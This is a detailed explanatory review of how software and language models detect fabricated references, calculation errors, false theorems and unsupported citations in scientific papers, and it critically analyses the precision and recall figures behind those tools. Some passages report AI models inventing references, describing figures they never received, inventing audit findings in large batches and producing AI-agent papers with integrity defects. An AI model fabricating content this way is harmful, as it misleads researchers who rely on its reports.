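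The publisher Frontiers reports a much lower figure from its in-house tool, which flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts. These problems include references to irrelevant or retracted papers, and Elena Vicario, the head of research integrity, said that some flags turn out to be harmless. The tool must therefore be detecting fabricated references in fewer than 5% of manuscripts. IOP Publishing, which specializes in physics, uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. Its head of peer review, Kim Eggleton, told Naddaf and Quill, "we just don't know how big the problem is".

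### The claim of a tenfold difference

Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says that when publishers try out the company's tool on submissions, it flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references as it does in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of these references before publication.

The claim comes from a company that sells screening to publishers, and it concerns flags, not confirmed fabrications. Submitted manuscripts would produce more flags even if every cited work existed, because copy editors have not yet corrected misspelled titles and missing authors. The delay between submission and publication also inflates the ratio. In the *Lancet* data, the rate of fabricated references grew by about 50% a quarter from mid-2024. If papers take two quarters to appear, the manuscripts a journal receives would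 contain more than twice as many fabrications as the papers it publishes on the same day, even if its editors removed none.

As an independent check, Sakai and colleagues ran their software on 3,097 submissions from 2025 whose authors had agreed to make them public. Of these, 27% had at least one flagged reference, compared with 18% of the papers published at the three conferences that year. The comparison is cleaner for papers with four or more flags, about three quarters of which are real cases. They made up 1.4% of the submissions and at most 0.7% of the published papers, at least a twofold difference. However, only about a fifth of authors make their submissions public, and they may be more or less careful than the rest.

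GPTZero confirmed hallucinated references in 17% of its ICLR sample and in 1.1% of accepted NeurIPS papers, an even larger ratio of about fifteen to one. But if the chairs' 1,000 manuscripts include every affected ICLR submission, the ICLR rate is at most 5%, and the ratio is less than five to one.

Submissions probably contain several times as many fabricated references as published papers, though nobody has shown that the ratio is ten. Journals and conferences reject many weak manuscripts without looking at the references, so even a tenfold difference would not mean that editors had found nine fabrications in ten. Yin and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into print and found that most fabrications survive in the papers that journals accept. Any filtering must therefore come mainly from rejecting whole manuscripts, and an author can send a rejected manuscript to another journal with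 the same references.

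## Searching published papers for wrong results and calculations

Software can find a wrong result in a new study only by comparing it with other numbers in the same paper, established mathematics, or the data and code behind the result, because no database lists the correct results the way databases list cited works.

### Checks that follow a fixed rule

The oldest automated checks compare a paper's numbers with one another. The program statcheck searches an article for statistical tests in the format that psychology journals use and recalculates each p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. For example, an article might report "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". In an ordinary two-sided test, a test statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036, so at least one of the three printed numbers must be wrong.

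Researchers have used statcheck on more than 250,000 tests in psychology, according to *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024). Automatic checks are harder in economics, where most tests appear in tables with many different layouts. Pütz and Bruns (2020) examined economics articles published before ChatGPT existed and found at least one strong reporting error, meaning one that changes whether a result counts as statistically significant, in 21.6% of them. The errors tended to favor significance, with markers such as asterisks next to results whose recalculated p-values did not justify them.

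The GRIM test applies to averages of whole-number answers. If 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, the mean must be a whole number divided by 20. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so the test would catch about four in five means that were wrong at random. With 100 or more people, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect any wrong means.

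*Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) examined whether a language model could extract the numbers for both checks. It is sensible to use the model only for reading and a fixed rule for the arithmetic, but if the model misreads a number, the rule will produce a false positive.

### The black plastic error

In late 2024, news media warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying amounts of flame retardants. The study behind the warning calculated a safe daily limit for a 60-kilogram adult by multiplying 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by 60, but gave the answer as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The exposure the study reported was about a tenth of the correct limit (*AI tools are spotting errors in research papers*, Nature, 2025).

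Statcheck and GRIM could not have caught this error, because the calculation is neither a statistical test nor a mean. A checker has to understand from the surrounding sentence that the two numbers should be multiplied. Researchers soon showed that a language model could find the mistake in seconds, and two projects set out to look for errors in other papers the same way.

Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers tested models and prompts on papers with known errors. Heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the project had analyzed about 500 papers by early 2025, with a false-alarm rate of around 10%, but does not specify whether that is a share of papers or of flags. A second project, YesNoError, analyzed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months and listed the flagged ones on its website, mostly before anyone had checked them. Newman said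 that finding experts to check the flags was the biggest bottleneck. YesNoError planned to attract experts by paying them in a cryptocurrency.

Neither project seems to have published a count of confirmed errors since. In May 2026 the Black Spatula website still included a request for volunteers to try o1 and Claude 3.5, which newer models had replaced long before.

### An audit of 2,500 machine-learning papers

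Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had the flags in a sample of the papers they audited checked by hand, so their audit provides much more evidence of how well the method works. They took 1,600 papers at random from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR, 2022 to 2025).

OpenAI's GPT-5 read each paper and listed its objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. The instructions excluded matters of judgment, such as novelty or the choice of experiments. A second copy of GPT-5 then reviewed the list, discarded mistakes it classified as false positives, and marked a mistake as "substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorted the mistakes into categories, and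 GPT-5 proposed corrections where it could.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%) had at least one flag. Of the flags, 54.0% concerned mathematics or formulas, 31.4% the text, 9.3% tables and figures, and 5.3% cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation. The checker marked at least one mistake as substantive in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

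To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. High precision is easier to reach here than in a search for fabricated references, because ordinary mistakes are far more common.

### A false theorem and a missing square root

One confirmed flag concerns an ICLR 2021 paper about a neural network that condenses a graph (a set of points joined by arrows) into a summary. Its Theorem 1 states that two different graphs never receive the same summary if each function in the network is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The proof goes from the assumption that two graphs have the same summary to the conclusion that their end points must have the same values.

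GPT-5 flagged this inference. The network computes its summary from an unordered collection of values, so equal summaries show only that the two collections are equal, not which value belongs to which point.

The person who reviewed the flag then found a counterexample. It uses two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points have the values 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. The network's update step swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so it is injective. After the update, the first graph has the values 1 and 3, and the second has 0 and 2. The network pools each graph's old and new values, which gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both cases. The graphs differ but their summaries are the same, so the theorem is false. GPT-5 had found a gap in the proof, which authors can sometimes repair, but the reviewer's counterexample showed that the theorem as stated could not be proved.

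In another case, GPT-5 flagged a correct statement as an error. The paper gave an upper bound on the difference between a sample statistic and the true value that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The software that converted the PDF to text lost the square root, so GPT-5 read 1/*n*. For a sample of 10,000, 1/√*n* is 1/100 and 1/*n* is 1/10,000.

Bianchi and colleagues tried to limit such extraction errors by choosing venues with single-column pages. They report that the resulting false positives are usually easy to recognize from the model's explanation. Other false positives came from unusual notation. One paper clearly defined the letter Z as a list of probabilities, but GPT-5 flagged it, probably because other papers use that letter for something else.

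### How far the figures hold

The researchers who ran the study also decided which flags were right. They drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had marked a mistake as substantive. Based on the shares for the three venues, such papers make up about 27% of the 2,500, and the study reports no precision for the other 73%. Precision could well be lower there, because a paper with one serious error may have been written carelessly throughout and so contain more real errors.

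Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that most papers contain mistakes. If only half of the flags were right, there would still be 2.3 real mistakes per paper, and about 90% of papers would have at least one if the mistakes were spread at random. Most of the mistakes are minor, but the headline of *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) says only that 99.2% of papers in top journals have problems. The study covered one field, and 99.2% is the share of papers with a flag, right or wrong.

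The count of substantive mistakes is less certain. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution with these counts because the researchers also disagreed among themselves.

To measure recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, six to a copy, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60% of the errors on average, ranging from 54% for cross-references to 67% for mathematics. If both the precision and the recall applied to the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, not 4.66. But the recall figure depends on which errors the team chose to plant, and nobody knows whether real errors are equally easy to find.

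The abstract overstates how well the checker repairs mistakes. It reports correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes identified, but that figure leaves out the mistakes for which GPT-5 proposed no repair. Of the 240 confirmed mistakes the researchers examined, GPT-5 proposed repairs for 207 and fixed 157 correctly, which is 65% of the 240.

The finding most relevant to AI is that flags per paper rose over time, from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Both series begin before ChatGPT, and Bianchi and colleagues describe the growth as steady, so some of it probably came before authors had chatbots. Longer files may explain part of the increase at NeurIPS, which began to require appendices in the main PDF only in 2024. But the number of flags also rose when the team checked only the first ten pages, so length cannot be the whole reason.

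The checker may also have contributed to the rise in flags. In the reference test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged real references far more often when they were recent. If GPT-5 also raises more false alarms about recent methods, the number of flags will grow even if authors are as careful as before. Bianchi and colleagues report only one precision figure for all years, so their results can't rule this out.

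The method cannot distinguish a language model's mistakes from a person's, but the earliest years give a rough limit on the share caused by language models. If people still made as many mistakes per paper as in those years, and language models had caused the entire increase since, the models would account for 36% of the flags at NeurIPS in 2025 and 21% at ICLR. The real share could be much smaller, or somewhat larger if authors now use AI to catch their own mistakes.

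### Tests with planted errors

Since late 2025, several other teams have measured recall on papers with known errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025, *FLAWS*) had language models rewrite passages in ICML 2025 conference papers so that a central claim no longer held. Alharbi (2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*) planted contradictions in ICLR 2026 submissions. Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) used ten psychology papers with altered or deleted passages. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*) made the broadest comparison of error types, using 15 preprints each from astrophysics and machine learning. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026, *Verifying the Verifiers*) tested checkers on evaluations of public policies.

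| Test | Field | Known errors | Best single system | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 713 | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning | 90 | GPT-5 with a filter | 60% |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | 145 | Pixtral-Large | 25% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 | Skepthical | 71% |
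| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Economics | One per paper | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Both tests in the first two rows used GPT-5, so their results show how much the choice of errors matters. Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial changes and gave the model ten attempts to name the passage with the error. With three attempts, it found only 19% of the errors. Bianchi and colleagues included simpler mistakes, such as typos in formulas and wrong cross-references.

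Alharbi's low detection rate is mostly due to the models, two open-weight systems that were far behind the best models by August 2026. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check numbers and figures. Giving the models the figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without them described figures the model had not received.

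In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the share of errors found also depended heavily on the model and prompt. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. No single recall figure therefore describes AI review, even within one field and one year.

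A model can also miss more errors when it reads many papers at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro recovered 50% of planted errors from single documents but 2.8% from large batches. In large batches it also invented findings, including a "telepathic squirrel". Checking one paper at a time avoids the problem.

The 99% recall in economics is the most recent result and the least like ordinary use. It applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several, as the average paper in the audit by Bianchi and colleagues seems to. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only with an earlier model, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. The trend is more informative. Recall on their benchmark rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to about 83% by February 2026 and 99% in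 July, so figures from 2025 are a poor guide to what a current model misses.

Omissions are hard to detect because nothing on the page is wrong. Litvak created errors by deleting information as well as changing it, for example by removing a statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. The eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, while combining different models caught considerably more. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a similar test across eight subject areas, the best configuration caught 71.6% of errors, almost the same as Litvak's best single system.

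High recall is of little use if the real errors are lost among false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Nobody checked the other 441, many of which may be correct because the original papers had flaws of their own.

Zubeldia and colleagues estimated false positives by running each system on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but the rate for flags about mathematics was much higher, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The team used language models and software to judge the flags, and did not count ambiguous ones as false. To check the mathematical flags, they used part of Skepthical, their own reviewing system, which may have biased the comparison in its favor.

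Planted errors may also be unlike any that an author would make, as *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, warns. The models' developers are instead building a test from corrections to mathematics papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 real errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and found significant limitations in the models of the time. Such errors are realistic, but they are biased toward those that people have been able to find.

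### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

Publishing flags before experts have examined them can lead to disputes, as happened in November 2026, when a widely shared post on X announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post said that 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited. Most of the 50,000 received only a superficial screening for signs such as plagiarism or leftover chatbot text, which found little. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the 872 errors came from detailed checks of 659 papers.

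Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the flags. The first concerned a paper that reported agreement between simulated and observed galaxies. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and did not consider it an error. The AI's proposed correction relied on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

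Torrey examined only papers he knew, so the exercise cannot establish how many of the 872 flags are wrong. It illustrates why Bianchi and colleagues excluded matters of judgment. Specialists judge whether a simulation matches observations well enough, and a model can flag a disputed interpretation as an error.

### Checks of mathematics papers

Mathematicians disagree less about what counts as an error, and they can often confirm one quickly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. If a model generates an explanation of why a lemma fails for *n* = 2, a mathematician can check it in minutes, whereas checking every proof in the paper might take weeks.

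Five out of five is encouraging, but the true precision could still be only about 50%. The result also seems to conflict with the many false mathematics flags that Zubeldia and colleagues found. The type of flag may explain part of the difference. A specific counterexample is either right or wrong, while a complaint that a step lacks justification may only mean that the author left out something routine. Castillo-Ramirez also used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, for at least one of the papers. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

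Even leading journals publish theorems that are false as written. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers into a formal language that a computer can check, then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for faults in the translations. In seven cases, the paper itself had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. Most of these assumptions were trivial ones that a specialist would supply without noticing. In 11 other cases, the translators had made the mistake. The audit covered only the statements of the theorems, not their proofs.

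Repeated AI checks can miss errors in proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses frontier models to referee papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released as advances on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

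In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for the mathematician Q. Tang, and OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro corrected the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version in three more reviews. OSVerify then found a second error, which again invalidated the argument. Closely related models may share blind spots, so three clean reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Litvak's repeated runs of one model suggest the same. The OSVerify examples are individual successes and do not show how often the system raises false alarms.

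A formal check can settle a disputed step. *KAPPA* (2026) combines language-model agents with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. In one statistics paper, the agents found that a corollary depended on a condition that the authors had not checked. They proved in Lean that the condition fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.585) and holds from log₂ 6 upward, which exactly matches the range in the published correction. The test was favorable because the developers chose three papers whose corrections they knew and whose proofs could mostly be expressed with Lean's library. They had also seen this paper's correction when they chose which of its results to check.

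### Errors that only data or code can reveal

One robotics paper in the audit by Bianchi and colleagues gives the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. A reader can tell from the paper that one number is wrong, but needs the authors' code to find out which. If both the text and the table had given 500 and the code had run 1,000, checking the paper alone would have missed the error.

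In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) used AI agents to audit 50 papers from two journals on mathematical optimization. The agents rebuilt the experiments from the papers' descriptions, ran the released code, and compared the results. They reported 1,105 possible errors, about 22 per paper. Authors and experts have not yet judged which are real, and Udell stresses that the findings do not show how common errors are.

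Such audits can detect several kinds of error. One paper claims to make a computation 2.5 times as fast, but the released timings show a factor of 1.32. In another, the proof uses straight-line distance while the code adds up absolute values, which turns a predicted decrease into an increase. A third divides by the wrong sample count, which makes every confidence interval 41% too wide. Counting only half of the samples would explain this error, since it would widen the intervals by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Udell's team also audited its own work and found that badly encoded labels had made 10 of its 66 benchmark problems degenerate.

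A model can miss discrepancies between a paper and its code even when it has the code. Udell reports that the best system tested found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies.

Reruns also fail for reasons other than a wrong result. In July 2026, an American company used AI agents to try to reproduce the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, according to 程. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. 程 overstates the failures by describing the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. Some lacked essential files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four relied on AI models that had since gone offline.

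Other cases were clear contradictions. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of reliability scores based on a particular judging model, but the released code contained neither that model nor a script to produce the table.

Without data or code, an auditor can do little to detect results that are wrong but internally consistent. An author or AI agent could invent measurements, analyze them correctly and report every number accurately. Such a paper could pass statcheck, GRIM and a check by a language model. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that an evaluation found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents. It says the results show the limits of checking only the finished manuscript.

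A record that links each result to its source would make the comparison much easier. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies. For 1.92 million of the figures in these studies, a ledger records which output file each one came from. With such a ledger, a program can compare a printed number with the original output without interpreting the paper. It would still have to rerun the code to check whether the output was right.

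## Checking whether a real source supports the claim

Readers can trace a paper's own results through its data and code, if the authors have released them. When a paper attributes a finding to another work, readers have to identify the exact claim, obtain the full text of the source, find the relevant passage and decide how well it supports the claim. This takes far more effort than confirming that the source exists.

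### One citation, step by step

Suppose a paper contains this sentence: "Reviewers rarely open the cited works, so one in six quotations in scientific papers is wrong, half of them seriously (12), and chatbots are making matters worse (13)." Reference 12 is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combines earlier studies of how accurately medical papers represent their sources. In this research, a quotation is any statement an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks.

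Readers cannot tell from the number 12 how much of the sentence rests on the review. Most would connect it to the two statements just before it, treat the opening clause as the author's own explanation, and leave the last clause to reference 13. Language models can get this wrong. In a test reported in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024), a sentence mentioned South China, Greenland and Svalbard, and its author had cited a source only for South China. The citation was sound, but GPT-4 Turbo marked it down because the source did not cover the other two places.

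To avoid such mistakes, in *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each claim before checking it. The model keeps only the part that the citation covers, makes the cited study the subject, and joins separate statements with "and". The example would become "The study found that one in six quotations in scientific papers is wrong and that half of the errors are serious."

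The second step is easy here because the review is free to read. Its abstract gives both the error rate, 16.9%, and the share of errors that were major, about half. But the checker also needs to read the methods section to learn that the total includes small slips and findings cited from a review article instead of the original study. Evidence is often scattered like this. The people who labeled citations for He and colleagues selected an average of seven relevant sentences per claim.

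Both figures are right, but they come from medicine, and the claim is about scientific papers in general. He and colleagues would call the claim "partially supported", because the source clearly supports at least one statement but the claim goes further than the source. They class this as a minor error. A lenient judge might accept the citation anyway, while a strict one might also object to calling an accurate but second-hand finding "wrong".

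### The error rate before AI

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which people compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were incorrect (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, made up 8.0% of all quotations. In an example from one early study, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

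An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%, a figure that others still quote. Many of the underlying studies counted errors per reference, although a paper may cite the same reference several times. The newer review corrects for this by assuming 1.56 quotations per reference. With the same correction, the 28 studies in the older review give 17.0%, so the difference between the two reviews' totals does not mean that authors have become more careful.

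The error rate shows no trend since the 1980s, though the confidence interval for the trend is compatible with a slow change, from 17% to about 13% or 20% over ten years. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find any rate from 5% to 46%.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots could have caused almost none of these errors. At the same rates, a 2025 paper with 50 quotations would contain about eight errors, four of them major, even if its authors had never used AI. An unsupported claim in a recent paper is therefore very weak evidence that a language model wrote it. Finding several fabricated references in one paper is stronger evidence, because they were much rarer before 2023.

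Citation errors occur when people misread sources, work under time pressure, or forget to update references when they revise a manuscript. Technical faults also cause them. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on moth pheromones that thousands of unrelated studies cite because of a fault in the system that resolves DOIs. One of those studies cites it for the contribution of organic materials to electronic devices.

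### Tests of automated checkers

The table compares four tests of automated checkers. Two of them, by Zhang and Abernethy and by He and colleagues, used citations from published papers. Liu and colleagues had researchers falsify correct citations, while Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, had a language model write false ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one label, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 score over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

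| Test | Citations tested | Origin of the errors | What the checker received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Abernethy | 250 | Published papers | Title, abstract and excerpts | 70% of labels right |
| He and colleagues | 144 | Published papers | Up to ten retrieved sentences | F1 of 0.69 on three labels |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,453 | Researchers | The relevant passage | F1 of 0.60 on ten labels |
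| Li and colleagues, open sources | 6,350 | A language model | Full text | 100%, best of three tries |
| Li and colleagues, paywalled sources | 3,810 | A language model | Later papers that cite the source | 80%, best of three tries |

Checkers did worst on real errors. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo identified 84% of the unsupported claims but only 63% of the fully supported ones. It marked claims down for small differences that people accept, such as when a sentence mentioned copper and its source discussed the same chemistry without naming copper. The older GPT-3.5 got 66% of the labels right from the titles alone, so a checker could get much of this test right just by comparing topics.

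He and colleagues tested separately how well the model found evidence and how well it judged it. With the original claims, GPT-5-mini scored 0.60. When the rewritten claims guided the search, it scored 0.69, and the search found 64% of the relevant sentences instead of 50%. When people had prepared both the claim and the evidence, it scored 0.75. Better searching could therefore improve the score, but the model still misjudged many citations even when given the right sentences. The test covers one field and only 144 citations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The team chose its models partly for their cost, and the leading models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

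Liu and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gave them the right passage. They report average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 when the models only had to separate correct from incorrect citations. These scores conflict with others in the same paper. Merging nine types of error into one does not change which citations a model labels correct, so the F1 for the label "correct" must be the same with or without merging. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it is 0.78, so the average over the two labels can be at most 0.89, but the paper reports 0.92.

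Whichever figures are right, the models were bad at judging how far a passage supported a claim. They almost always recognized a passage that had nothing to do with the claim (F1 of 0.92 to 0.99). But F1 was only 0.28 to 0.53 for claims that went beyond a specific finding, like the one in the worked example. It was 0.19 to 0.43 for claims with one supported part and one that the passage did not address, although the test had just 25 of these.

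The perfect score that Li and colleagues report for their program, BibAgent, is less impressive than it looks. BibAgent passed an item if at least one of three answers was right and gave the right reason. A checker that succeeds 60% of the time on each independent try would pass 94% of items under this rule. All 6,350 items are false citations, so the test does not measure how often BibAgent would reject a sound one.

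*ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that write and check papers, tested its citation checker on both sound citations and planted errors. In three runs, the checker caught every planted error and raised no false alarms. One planted error was a sentence about robust loss functions that cited a paper proposing a different technique, loss correction.

Planted errors may be much easier to detect than real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark for spotting nonexistent references, which is a simpler task than checking whether a source supports a claim. GPT-5.2's F1 on that benchmark fell from 96% for generated cases to 33% for real ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether there is a similar drop for unsupported claims.

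Unsupported claims, like wrong results, are common, so a checker can reach high precision more easily than in a search for fabricated references. Suppose it finds 90% of major errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other quotations. If 8% of quotations contain a major error, 44% of its flags will be right. A search for fabricated references with the same detection and false-flag rates would have a precision of about 2%, even at the rate of one in 370 that Yin and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers. An editor could therefore use a mediocre claim checker to decide which citations to read first. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) recommends roughly this for medical journals, with software sorting the citations and editors and reviewers judging them.

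### Sources behind paywalls

Most of these tests avoid the problem of getting access to sources. Zhang and Abernethy had an abstract or a PDF for every source, and Liu and colleagues supplied the passage. The study by He and colleagues started with 2,000 pairs of citing and cited articles, of which 957 were usable.

BibAgent is the exception. If it can't read a source, it collects open-access papers that cite the same source and extracts what each attributes to it. It groups similar statements and gives each group a weight based on how often other papers cite its members and on the standing of their journals. Each group then votes on the claim: +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The total is

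*V* = *v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …,

where *v* is a group's vote and *w* its weight, and the weights add up to 1. BibAgent accepts the citation if *V* is above 0.3 and flags it if *V* is below −0.3. If groups with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 vote +1, −1 and 0, *V* is 0.2 and BibAgent gives no verdict. It also gives none if it finds fewer than six citing papers.

With GPT-5, this method passed 80% of the paywalled items, compared with 36% when GPT-5 searched the web instead. The test left out errors that only a reader of the whole paper could detect. It also favored the method because its sources were the most-cited recent articles in the leading journals of 254 fields, and an ordinary article may not have six open-access papers that cite it for the same point.

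A more basic weakness is that later authors may all repeat the same mistake. Liu and colleagues give the example of a review that counted how many focus groups published studies had used. The numbers ranged from 1 to 96, and the review recommended none of them. The same team later examined 205 articles that cited the review and found that 50.7% presented such descriptive findings as recommendations. If BibAgent used these articles to check whether the review had recommended a number, the votes might cancel out. If the mistaken articles had more than 65% of the weight, BibAgent would accept the false claim. The method is therefore least reliable for errors that have already spread widely. For example, hundreds of papers uncritically cited a 1980 letter on opioid addiction, and those citations may have contributed to the opioid crisis in the United States.

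### How often human judges agree

Researchers measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if the judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Baethge and Jergas found an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it. Kappa was 0.75 in a study by He and colleagues that used three labels, and 0.63 and 0.76 in two small samples studied by Liu and colleagues.

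The lowest value comes from biomedical citations that Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used to test their checker in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*. The judges agreed almost perfectly on which words a citation covered (0.96) but much less on whether the source supported them (0.31). Li and colleagues report that 39% of the citations in this set are inaccurate. If two judges each reject 39% of citations, a kappa of 0.31 means that they agree on about 67%, compared with 52% by chance. The best model got 69% right, so doubtful labels may limit its score as much as its own mistakes do.

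According to Baethge and Jergas, agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones. An audit that reports only the total number of errors may therefore combine more reliable findings with less reliable ones.

### Comparing papers from before and after 2023

No published audit seems to have measured unsupported claims in a large body of papers and compared papers from before and after the spread of chatbots. Sarol and colleagues came closest. They ran their checker on 2,898 citations to the 100 most-cited articles in the open part of PubMed Central, and it flagged 34% of the citations. Nobody checked those flags by hand, and the results do not separate earlier papers from later ones.

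The 34% is hard to interpret, because the checker caught only 113 of 220 known errors (51%) in its test. If 39% of the test citations were wrong, its overall accuracy of 69% implies that it also flagged about 20% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 45% of the citations in the new papers would be wrong. If the checker instead flagged 30% of the correct citations in the new papers, only 18% would be wrong. The team also reports that 98 of the 100 articles had at least one inaccurate citation, but with about 29 citations per article, a checker that flags a fifth of correct citations would flag nearly every article even if all the citations were accurate.

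A comparison over time could use Yin and colleagues' method for references, which treats the error rate before chatbots as normal and counts only the excess. But the normal rate for claims is so high that a realistic excess would be hard to detect. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models were used on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. If AI had doubled the rate of major errors in that share of papers and left the rest unchanged, the overall rate would have risen from 8.0% to 9.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, judges would have to check about 10,500 quotations from each period, or about two thirds as many in total as the 46 earlier studies checked over four decades. They would need to check more if errors cluster in certain papers.

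Software could check that many, but its error rate would have to stay almost constant between the two periods. With the checker that Sarol and colleagues used, the rise to 9.1% would increase the share of flagged citations by only about a third of a percentage point. Wrongly flagging 20.4% of correct citations instead of 20% would have the same effect. Researchers would therefore need large hand-checked samples from both periods, especially because some models wrongly flag recent work more often.

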